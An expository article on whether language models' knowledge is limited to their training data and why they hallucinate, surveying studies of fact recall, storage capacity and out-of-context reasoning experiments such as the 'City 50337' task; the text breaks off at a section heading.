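# Is a language model's knowledge limited to its training data, and is that why it hallucinates?

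## What does it mean to say that a model knows only its training data?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn to write text, a small piece at a time, from an enormous body of text written by people. Many people believe that a model can know only what was in that text, and that if it makes false statements, the cause must therefore lie in its training. Researchers call false statements hallucinations when they are plausible and the model presents them as fact.

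Both beliefs are too vague to test as stated. People mean different things when they say a model knows only its training data, and "hallucination" has two competing definitions, so some true statements count as hallucinations under one but not the other. Clarifying the two beliefs requires a rough picture of how a model is made.

### How developers make a language model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The program turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, in which a layer scores how relevant the tokens are to one another and blends their numbers in proportion to the scores. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) describes this procedure, called attention, in detail. The final result is a probability for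 every token in the model's vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and thousands of other tokens tiny ones. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

The weights are the adjustable numbers in this arithmetic, often hundreds of billions of them. They start out random, and pretraining sets them. The training program takes a passage from the training corpus, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really comes next, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made *p* larger. The goal is to minimize −log *p*, averaged over the corpus. This value is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so confident mistakes add much more to the average. The formula doesn't include whether the text is true, so a sentence from an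 encyclopedia and one from a conspiracy forum count in the same way.

Training corpora are too large for anyone to read. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, estimates that small open models such as Llama 3 are trained on roughly 2 to 15 trillion tokens. All of Wikipedia, at about 6 billion tokens, would make up about 0.3 percent of the smallest of these corpora. Most of the rest comes from the web, including arguments on forums.

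Pretraining yields a base model, which continues documents but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then post-train it to behave like one, using sample answers, people's preferences between answers and, increasingly, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks this last method into three steps: generate several attempts, evaluate them with an outside signal, and make the successful ones more likely. The signal may come from an answer key, a compiler or a program that checks proofs.

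At this stage it is already unclear what counts as "training data", because when a proof checker accepts an attempt, it supplies a verdict that no document in the corpus contained. Someone who says that a model knows only its training data has to decide whether such verdicts count. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) argues that these verdicts change less than one might suppose. The checker can only select among attempts that the model already produces, so if the base model never produces a correct solution, there is nothing to reinforce. The paper describes the process as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". But repeated selection can change a model a great deal, and the paper's argument sets no limit on how much.

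A model's training corpus ends at some date, called the training cutoff. The weights hold no reports of later events unless someone trains the model again. Chatbots get around this by searching the web or reading documents that the user supplies, which makes "what the model knows" ambiguous. A model with no access to a company's internal files will fail on questions about them, but it may well answer correctly if the relevant page is in the prompt. Everyone agrees that a model can report things its corpus lacked when the prompt contains them. The dispute is about knowledge in the weights, meaning what the model can answer when no prompt, search or other tool supplies the answer.

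### Where the claim comes from

The best-known slogan in the debate, "stochastic parrot", is about meaning more than about facts. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". Bender and colleagues argue that a language pairs forms, such as words and sentences, with meanings, but the training data contains only the forms. They conclude that a model has no access to meaning, and that when its output seems coherent, the coherence comes from the reader, who is used to finding an intention behind words.

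A model that works this way can still be expected to produce true sentences that nobody wrote, because stitching sequences together makes new ones, and some of those will be true. The phrase "stochastic parrot" has nonetheless become shorthand for a machine that can only repeat. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the original passage, calls the analogy increasingly contested and notes that Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, two of the paper's four authors, published updates on it in 2026.

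In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) compared ChatGPT to a Xerox photocopier that altered a German construction firm's floor plan. Three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13. The machine saved space by storing similar-looking patches of the image once and reusing them, and the three labels were similar enough to be stored as one. Chiang proposed that ChatGPT is a compressed copy of the web in the same sense. It keeps the gist, discards most of the detail, and fills the gaps with something plausible. On this view, hallucinations are compression artifacts that, like the wrong room sizes, show no visible sign of error.

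Chiang's example shows that this view is subtler than "it only repeats". GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, almost always added two-digit numbers correctly, and Chiang conceded that most of its correct sums appear nowhere on the web, since few pages contain text such as "245 + 821". But its accuracy fell to 10 percent with five-digit numbers, apparently because it did not carry the 1, although the web is full of explanations of carrying. So GPT-3 could do sums that were not in its training data, but it had not learned the general rule for addition.

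Chiang also said what would make him give up the analogy. Resaving a JPEG makes it worse each time, so the comparison with lossy compression would no longer apply if models wrote text good enough to train other models on. Something close to that has since happened. Kambhampati and colleagues report that training a second model on the checked outputs of a reasoning model (one that post-training has taught to write out intermediate steps) can close the gap between the two, and that the second model sometimes does better. A filter had first removed the attempts with wrong answers, a step that photocopying lacks. By Chiang's test, the analogy has failed for these systems as wholes, though it may still describe how a model recalls a fact it has only partly retained.

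*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) puts the claim that a model knows only its training data in technical terms, calling language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, using counts from a corpus. Kambhampati estimated that GPT-3.5, the model in the first ChatGPT, was roughly a 3,001-gram model, meaning it predicts each word from the previous 3,000. Any corpus contains only a tiny fraction of the possible 3,000-word passages, so the model cannot look up what came next. It has to reconstruct a likely continuation, which Kambhampati calls "universal approximate retrieval". He concluded that the mixing this involves makes a model seem creative and also makes it hallucinate.

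Kambhampati still holds this view as a working hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he places reasoning models between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In an experiment from his laboratory, replacing a model's correct intermediate steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not hurt its performance on a formal reasoning task. This is good evidence that the written steps need not cause the answer, but weaker evidence that the model retrieved the answer, since it might compute something that its written steps do not reflect. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view, that "the model is reasoning like a human would".

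### Containment, closure and distribution

These writers are not all making the same claim, and popular versions blur them further. It helps to pull three readings apart.

The containment claim is that a model can know only what some training document states. Brunello comes closest to asserting it, writing that a model's knowledge base holds "at most the same information that is contained in the pre-training dataset". But this sentence could also allow a model to know what follows from its training documents, because on a strict view of information, whatever can be deduced from a set of statements was in a sense already there.

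On the closure claim, the more generous reading, a model can know anything stated or implied in its training data, but nothing else. None of the writers above defends this claim by name, but one can reach it from an argument that Chiang attributes to the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. That program would answer every sum correctly, including those not in the file. A model that compressed its training data that well would have access to a great deal that the data only imply. Chiang complained that GPT-3 had not achieved this.

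The distribution claim is that a model is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data, whether or not the answers are stated in that data or can be inferred from it. Approximate retrieval is one version of this claim, and Højer (2025) gives a mathematical version in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. Let κ(·|*x*) be the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token after a text *x*, and let *t* be a change to the text that preserves its logic, such as reordering the premises of an argument. A system that followed logic would give nearly the same probabilities before and after the change, so the distance between κ(·|*x*) and κ(·|*t*(*x*)) would be close to zero. Training on next tokens does not require this. Højer argues that when the distance is small, it is because the corpus happened to contain that regularity.

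Højer's formalism treats the model as a Markov process, a system whose next output depends only on its present state. Any program with a finite memory fits this description, including one that proves theorems flawlessly, so the description alone does not settle the argument. The argument depends on the training objective, which rewards matching the corpus and rewards logic only to the extent that it improves the match.

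The readings differ on what a model can know. On every reading, it can know the capital of France, because many documents state it and many people have asked about it. But suppose that one document mentions that Ana is Ben's mother, another that Ben is Carla's father, and none connects Ana with Carla. The containment claim rules out knowing that Ana is Carla's grandmother. The closure claim allows it, and so does the distribution claim, provided that enough of the corpus resembles questions about families.

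The third question is a disguised version of Blocksworld, a standard exercise in AI planning in which the solver is given blocks in one arrangement and must list the moves that produce another. Kambhampati wanted to know whether models that solved such problems were planning or remembering. He compared the difficulty to an interviewer's in asking why manhole covers are round, a question that may once have tested reasoning but now mostly tests whether candidates have studied the question bank. His group therefore used Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same problems but renames the objects and actions. The prompt supplies the rules, and conventional planning software solves the renamed version as easily as the original.

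Language models solved far fewer problems when the problems were disguised. In results that Kambhampati and colleagues report, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 plain problems and 1 of 600 disguised ones, and the largest Llama 3.1 model went from 376 to 5. For these models the distribution claim looks right, and the closure claim seems to greatly overstate what they could do. Results for the early reasoning models are harder to interpret. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 587 plain problems and 317 disguised ones, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 solved 582 and 256. They still solved only about half as many problems after the renaming, which is hard to explain if they were simply planning. But it is also hard to see how o1-preview could have recalled more than 300 correct plans in an unfamiliar vocabulary. All of these models are old by now, and their scores are more useful for illustrating the claims than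 for judging current systems.

| | Capital of France (stated) | Ana is Carla's grandmother (implied) | Renamed block puzzle (unusual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment claim | Can know | Cannot know | Cannot know |
| Closure claim | Can know | Can know | Can know, since the plan follows from the rules |
| Distribution claim | Reliable | Reliable if such questions are familiar | Unreliable |

The distribution claim has a weakness that the other two lack, because it depends on the vague word "resembles." If a model solves a renamed puzzle, a critic can always reply that the puzzle resembled something in the corpus, and in some respect it will have. The claim can fail a test only if someone decides beforehand what counts as resemblance, as Kambhampati's group did by changing only the names.

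### Birthdays and theorems

Whether the difference between containment and closure matters depends on the kind of fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) contrast spelling, which has patterns that a model can learn, with birthdays, which have none. Knowing a million other people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out a stranger's. A fact that can't be worked out from patterns in other facts is an arbitrary fact. The containment and closure claims are equivalent for arbitrary facts, because nothing else in the corpus implies a missing one, so the popular belief is well founded for these facts. If no document gives a birthday and no later training or prompt supplies it, a model can guess, but its chance of being right is about 1 in 365.

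Derivable truths are at the other end. One can reach them by reasoning from what is already given, as with the number of Ds in a word or any theorem of mathematics. The containment and closure claims differ most here. The containment claim limits a model to theorems that somebody has written down. The closure claim hardly limits it, since every theorem follows from its axioms, and the axioms are in any large corpus. Whether a model can find the derivation is a separate, practical question. People who argue that a model cannot know anything new because "it's all in the training data" often confuse the two claims.

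Many facts fall between these extremes. A country's capital is mostly arbitrary, but always guessing the largest city does better than chance. Whether a fact is arbitrary also depends on which other facts are available. If one document identifies the stranger as a twin and another gives her twin brother's birthday, her own birthday is no longer arbitrary.

### What "know" means for a machine

In this dispute, the workable definition of "know" is behavioural: a model knows something if it reliably gives the correct answer when asked. We have little choice but to use this definition because, as Brunello notes, no one can currently map precisely what a model has learned except by questioning it and checking its answers. Reliability matters as much as correctness. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July,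 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. Even if one of those dates had been right, the model would not have known his birthday, because it gave a different answer each time.

Philosophers usually require more for knowledge than the behavioural sense does. On the traditional account, you know something if you believe it, your belief is justified, and it is true. Most philosophers now add a condition to exclude beliefs that are true by luck. The behavioural sense also requires truth, and because it requires reliability, it excludes most lucky answers. But it doesn't require belief, justification, or any grasp of what the words mean. Bender and colleagues say a model cannot grasp meaning, so they could accept every correct answer a model gives and still deny that it knows anything.

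These omissions also matter in practice. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that "you want the right answer for the right reason", because the right reason lets people trust a system on questions they cannot check. A model that answers familiar questions well for a bad reason will go wrong on unfamiliar ones. The behavioural test detects this only if the questions are varied enough.

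### Two definitions of hallucination

Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so they judge a model's output against the world. They mention a common alternative, which counts any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt as a hallucination. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for a definition of this kind in *HalluLens*. They define hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to and reserve "factuality" for agreement with the world.

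Bang and colleagues judge hallucination against the training data rather than the truth, partly because the truth changes over time and people contest it, whereas the corpus stays fixed. Hallucination and factual error also have different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination without giving it new information, while a search engine supplies facts it never had. And it is odd to say that a model made something up when it faithfully repeated a mistake from its sources. If the corpus ends in 2023 and a user in 2025 asks who hosted the latest Summer Olympics, the answer "Tokyo" is false, but by this definition it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data.

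The definition is hard to apply in practice because outsiders rarely have the corpus and could not search all of it for support if they did. To get around this, Bang and colleagues assumed that the leading models had trained on Wikipedia, wrote questions from its pages, and checked the models' answers against those pages. This is sensible, but it uses Wikipedia as a proxy for both the training data and the truth, so the benchmark seldom separates the two definitions.

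Researchers also divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. The distinction comes from work on translation and summarization, where a model always has a source text. There, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one goes beyond it. In Brunello's example, if the source states that apples can be green, yellow or red, "apples can only be blue" is intrinsic and "all apples are delicious" is extrinsic. Chatbots often have no source text, so later authors adapted the terms. Intrinsic errors now conflict with the prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word has only one. Definitions of "extrinsic" vary more. Bang and colleagues use it to mean inconsistent with the training data, while Kalai and colleagues also include conflict with external reality.

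For false statements, the choice of definition often makes no difference. Kalai and colleagues observe that if everything in the corpus is true, a factual error cannot be grounded in it, so the error counts as a hallucination under either definition. The problem arises with true statements. In 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem in geometry by proving a theorem that nobody had proved before. No document in its corpus stated the result. If grounding means that some document states the claim, this discovery counts as a hallucination, as does any other true statement that a model is the first to make.

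One can repair the definition by counting whatever the corpus implies as grounded. The theorem then no longer counts as a hallucination, since it follows from axioms in the corpus. But this again moves from containment to closure, and identifying a hallucination now requires working out what trillions of tokens of partly contradictory text imply. The repaired definition would also still count a correct hunch about a new drug or an undiscovered fossil as a hallucination when the corpus suggests it without implying it. Defining hallucination as falsehood is better for asking why models state falsehoods, because it leaves open the disputed question of whether the falsehoods came from the corpus.

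## How closely does a model's recall follow what its training text says?

The claim that a model knows only what its training data states should hold best for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If it is right, a model will fail on any such fact that no document states. Many people also assume the converse, that a model can repeat whatever its training data states. Researchers have tested both ideas by counting how often a fact appears in the training data and then asking models about it.

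### Counting the documents behind an answer

In an early large-scale study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in several training corpora mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. They used software to identify the person, place or thing each phrase referred to. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest version of the open model BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55 percent when 10,000 documents did.

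A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of 300 documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question. The counts therefore overstate, perhaps threefold, how often a corpus states a fact.

People who could see the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, so the correlation doesn't seem to arise because rare facts make for harder questions. Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. It had also trained for 30 percent fewer steps,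 which hurt its performance slightly overall, but the drop on these questions is still good evidence that the documents produce the knowledge.

Most facts lie in the "long tail", meaning that each appears in only a few documents. Larger versions of BLOOM also did better on questions about these facts, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, several thousand times as many as BLOOM has, to answer long-tail questions competitively.

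### Searching the whole corpus

Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions for which they found no relevant document, so their study cannot show what happens when the answer is missing. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) covers that case using nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining corpus, 97.2 million educational web pages, is public. For each of 14,180 questions from two standard collections, a search engine fetched the 100 best-matching pages, and a program looked for the answer in them. Another language model then checked whether the passage containing the answer actually addressed the question. This process found a confirmed answer for about two-thirds of the questions typed into Google and 71 percent of those based on Wikipedia passages.

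The results strongly favour the containment claim for facts of this kind. When the search found no answer in the corpus, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the expected answer to 0.8 percent of the Google questions and 1.5 percent of the Wikipedia ones. When the corpus did contain the answer, those figures were 19.6 and 11.4 percent. The search may have missed some answers, and a few of the questions it found no answer to, such as one about "last year's" basketball champions, have no fixed answer. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap.

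The same experiment counts against the archive idea. Even the best nanochat model, with 2.2 billion parameters, answered only 25 to 28 percent of the Google questions whose answers were in its corpus, depending on how strict the marking was. The larger models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than fifty documents as when it appeared in one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, recalled almost nothing however often the answer appeared. Some of these failures have little to do with memory, since the best model still got only about half of the Google questions right when Gu and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt.

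Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained their own models so that they knew which facts each model had been trained on and when. They first labelled the people, places and things mentioned throughout English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions. In an article about a quarterback, for example, the labels distinguish Buffalo the football team from Buffalo the city and link "the team" to the right one. They then trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on this text alone. On a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects, the models reached 7.4 percent accuracy overall, but 66 percent on questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the text.

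Because all 12 models were trained on the same text, Gottesman and colleagues could isolate the effect of size. Larger models learned more of the facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly more of the rarer ones. Frequency was not the only factor, though. During training, the 1-billion-parameter model learned some facts that had appeared only one to ten times and forgot others that had appeared more than a thousand times. It did better on frequent facts when the text named both the subject and the answer instead of using phrases such as "the 47th president".

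The name used in a question affects recall in other models as well. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Pythia-12B, an open model with a public corpus, by asking about the same things under their usual and alternative names. It reports that accuracy rose with the frequency of the particular name, but followed the frequency of the thing itself more closely. If the model only looked up strings, accuracy would follow the name's frequency more closely. Pythia seems to combine at least some of the information it learns about a thing under different names.

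### What models know about the long tail

These corpus studies used small models. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive study of what larger models know, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They took 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia and wrote a question about each in both Arabic and English, about 1.58 million questions in all. They asked five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, each question eight times. They counted a fact as known if at least 75 percent of the answers were right, and as unknown if fewer than 25 percent were.

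Depending on the model and the language, 67 to 93 percent of the facts were unknown. Even for the tenth of facts with the most popular subjects, every model's unknown share was at least 58 percent. Larger models did better, but most facts were still unknown. For Google's Gemma 4 in Arabic, the share of known facts was 6.5 percent with 12 billion parameters and 12.9 percent with 31 billion, but 83 percent were still unknown to the larger version.

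These percentages are imprecise because the automatic marking was wrong in 4.6 to 13.4 percent of cases for the four models checked, mostly because it rejected correct answers. Aijaz and colleagues also could not inspect the models' training data, but it probably contained many of these facts, since developers routinely include Wikipedia.

The paper's title refers to how much the gaps in the models' knowledge overlap. Of the facts that at least one of two models from different developers didn't know, 75 to 91 percent were unknown to both. Of the facts that at least one knew, 16 to 61 percent were known to both. Much of this difference arises because each model didn't know the answers to most of the questions, so their gaps had to overlap. Relative to chance, the models overlapped more in what they knew, at 5 to 12 times the expected amount, than in what they didn't know, at 1.1 to 1.6 times.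 One would expect this if the models learned from similar text, and Kandpal and colleagues found that different corpora cover much the same facts.

Letting a model reason before answering added little. With reasoning switched on, the smaller Gemma's known share in Arabic rose from 6.5 to 9.0 percent. Raising the reasoning setting of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from low to high made its reasoning about 20 times as long but added only 4.6 percentage points in Arabic. In English, the highest setting did slightly worse than the middle one.

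Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, describe the effect of reasoning on simple factual questions as substantial. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Gemma's gain of 2.5 points is also a relative gain of 38 percent. Gekhman and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the model recalling related facts before it answers, which can hurt the answer if the model makes those facts up. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models do not do their best reasoning on recall questions by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve it. Reasoning may therefore be able to help recall more than current results show.

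Whether models could recall more depends on whether the "unknown" facts are missing or are stored but not recalled. Aijaz and colleagues argue that they are missing, chiefly because 91 to 98 percent of them never came up in any of the eight answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give reason for caution in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia by showing a model the article up to where each fact appears and checking whether it could supply the fact. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when asked ordinary questions. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

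Calderon and colleagues set a generous test for storage and a strict one for recall, which required a model to answer four questions per fact, two of them reversed to ask for the subject instead of the answer. They also tested stronger models than Aijaz and colleagues did, on facts from across Wikipedia. Their results show that failing a plain question eight times is weak evidence that a model hasn't stored a fact, since it might recall the fact in the right context. For rare facts in the strongest models, recall seems to be a bigger obstacle than storage. But given the generous storage test and the different models and facts, the results do not show that Gemma has stored the Arab-culture facts.

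### How many facts fit in the weights

A model's weights can hold only a limited number of bits of information. Specifying one of *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits, so a birthday, one of 365 days, takes about 8.5 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by inventing millions of people and training models on their biographies. They chose each person's details at random from 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 degree subjects and 263 employers. That gives about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations, or 47.6 bits per person.

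When training presented each fact 1,000 times, models stored about 2 bits per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could then store 14 billion bits, enough for 294 million people at 47.6 bits each, ignoring the bits needed to store their names. With only 100 presentations per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless as well, capacity for the useful facts fell another twentyfold. Labelling the useful text, much as a web address marks a page as coming from Wikipedia, reduced that twentyfold loss to twofold. The experiments used models of up to about half a billion parameters, so the numbers of people here and below are extrapolations.

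| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | People a 7-billion-parameter model could store |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 presentations per fact | 2 | 294 million |
| 100 presentations | 1 | 147 million |
| 100 presentations, seven-eighths useless text | 0.05 | 7 million |
| The same, with useful text labelled | 0.5 | 74 million |

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated how much shorter a description of the strings became with the model's help. They call their figure a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Their method counts all information about the exact strings, even a slight increase in the probability the model gives the right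 token. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only information about the people, though their models also had to learn the English sentences around it. A third estimate, from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), is 0.78 bits per parameter, for models memorising random labels. The three estimates need not agree, because they measure different things.

Even by the high estimate, a model can't store a complete copy of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes, which is about 1/2,000 the size of that text and far smaller than compression could make it.

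But a shortage of space does not explain the gaps in Gemma's recall of the Arab-culture facts. At a generous 50 bits each, the 791,060 facts come to about 40 million bits, less than a thousandth of what 31 billion parameters could store at 2 bits each. Gemma could hold them all if its developers trained it on little else. In ordinary pretraining, these facts share the model's capacity with everything else in the corpus, and most probably appear too rarely to be stored.

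Recall still depends heavily on model size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on increasingly obscure questions, and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Part of this fit arises because Li discarded any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. A more telling result is that newer models did no better on Li's questions than older models of the same size, even though on common benchmarks they match older models several times their size. Li argues that better training can compress a skill, because a skill follows rules, but a fact such as the year a museum opened has to be stored. If that is right, better training methods alone will not do much to reduce Kandpal and colleagues' estimate of a quadrillion parameters.

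Size and frequency can partly make up for each other. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ),

where *P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the number of academic works on the topic, a stand-in for how often it appears in the corpus. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The formula explained 60 percent of the variation in quality. In the middle of the range, a tenfold larger model typically scored about 0.22 higher within its family, while a topic with ten times as many works scored about 0.08 higher.

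Smith and colleagues suggest that a model has to store more facts than it has independent directions in its internal lists of numbers, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other during recall. With *N* directions, two facts typically overlap by about 1/√*N*. More parameters reduce the interference, and more mentions of a fact strengthen its signal. The data are consistent with this explanation but would also be consistent with others.

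### Training on a list of facts

It is hard to be sure what a model trained on natural text has read. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by replacing text with a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact in three parts, such as an album, the relation "has track" and a song title. They trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on these facts alone, and every fact appeared exactly once in each pass through the data. They then gave the models the first two parts of a fact and asked for the third.

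On the smallest dataset, about 6.5 million triples, the largest and longest-trained model still got about 5 percent of its training facts wrong. Always choosing the most probable token cut this to about 1.5 percent, but the model then left out more of the valid answers when there were several, as with the tracks on an album. Reaching low error rates took 20 or more passes over the data and a model about ten times larger than the usual guideline recommends for that much data. Adding more facts made a model of any given size less accurate. Storage capacity was probably not the limit here either, since the largest model could store nearly 500 bits per triple at 2 bits per parameter.

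Hron and colleagues also tested facts about subjects that they had kept out of training entirely. No model got its error rate below 50 percent, and they take this as proof that many of the facts have to be memorised. But the best models came close, completing nearly half of these triples correctly without having seen them. This is probably because some relations have only a few common values, so a model that has learned the pattern can guess well. Such guesses may depend too much on luck to count as knowledge. There was also a trade-off between memorising and generalising, since the number of training passes that minimised errors on training facts tended to make these guesses worse.

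A model may fail to recall a fact that appears in its training text. It is harder to judge from these studies whether a fact has to appear there for a model to know it, because several of them chose facts that a model could hardly know otherwise. Li removed questions that a model could answer by calculation, and Calderon and colleagues removed facts that it could guess. For the remaining facts, such as birthdays and founding years, the claim that a model knows only what its training text contains holds up well. The studies provide little evidence about facts that follow from others in the text. Testing those would require experiments that include the premises in the training text but leave out the conclusion.

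## Can a model learn a fact that no training document states?

Researchers test the containment claim by teaching a model the premises of a conclusion, keeping the conclusion out of every training document, and then asking for it in a prompt that repeats none of the premises. Most fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model a little further on new documents. These documents usually describe invented people, places or programs, so that the model cannot have learned the answer in pretraining. If the model answers correctly, it has done out-of-context reasoning, so called because the premises are in its weights and not in its context (the prompt).

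In an early experiment of this kind, *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. The documents stated that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German but never showed it doing so. The test prompt was an ordinary question to Pangolin in English. When the documents repeated each description in the same words, the model almost never behaved as described. It began to succeed once the documents also paraphrased the descriptions, and larger models did better. The model sometimes succeeded even when the prompt mentioned only Pangolin's maker, Latent AI, so that it had to combine two documents.

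Varied wording also helps a model recall facts that its training text does state. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), Allen-Zhu describes an earlier result from the same series, in which a model often could not answer a question about a fact it had seen 100 times in identical words, but could once the text stated the fact in different ways.

The Pangolin example only mildly challenges the claim that a model's knowledge is limited to its training data, because a training document stated what the chatbot does. The model had to act on that statement rather than work out the fact for itself.

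### City 50337

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) built training sets in which no single document reveals the fact to be learned. They assigned code names such as "City 50337" to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and one identified by its real name. One statement put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. That distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney, and combining it with distances from several other cities narrows the location to roughly one point.

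The statements left out every real city within 2,000 km of the coded one, because the distance to a nearby city would almost give the answer away. Treutlein and colleagues also added noise to the distances so they wouldn't match figures memorised in pretraining. No document named the coded city or its country, or gave any other fact about it.

When asked which city the code name stood for, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56 percent of the time, without writing out any reasoning. They could also use the answer to choose a typical food of City 50337, giving the right food an average probability of 57 percent when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. To rule out lucky guessing, Treutlein and colleagues checked how often the models gave the same answers for the other code names, and the scores were consistently higher for the correct names.

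Another task used 19 simple arithmetic functions with random six-letter names. Each document gave one input and its output, for example that the function turns 19 into 6. The models could then correctly define most of the simple functions, in this case as "divide by 3 and round down". They even defined "add 883", which is unlikely to be a common textbook exercise, but struggled with functions that both multiply and add.

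These results are hard to reconcile with the containment claim. The models often produced the statement "City 50337 is Paris", which is true within the experiment but appeared in no training document.

A third task provides some evidence against the closure claim, which limits a model's knowledge to what its training data imply. Each document recorded a single flip of a biased coin. Telling a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time from one that does so 70 percent of the time, with 90 percent confidence, takes at least 122 flips, and even then the flips make one bias more probable without implying it. The models were not accurate in absolute terms, but the ones trained on the 80 percent coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than the ones trained on the 70 percent coin. That difference was enough to correctly sort 22 of 24 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 by the coin they were trained on.

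Performance varied by task and model. In the hardest variant, the documents mixed the outputs of two unnamed functions, and the models identified the pair only somewhat more often than chance. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Both models are old, and the training sets were far more concentrated than a web corpus, where the clues to a fact may lie among billions of irrelevant pages. The experiments show that models can learn this way, but not how often they do so in pretraining.

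Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked the same questions. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task and essentially failed on the cities and coins. This makes it unlikely that the fine-tuned models recall the distances and work out the city only when asked, and they seem to form the conclusion during training.

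### A simpler mechanism

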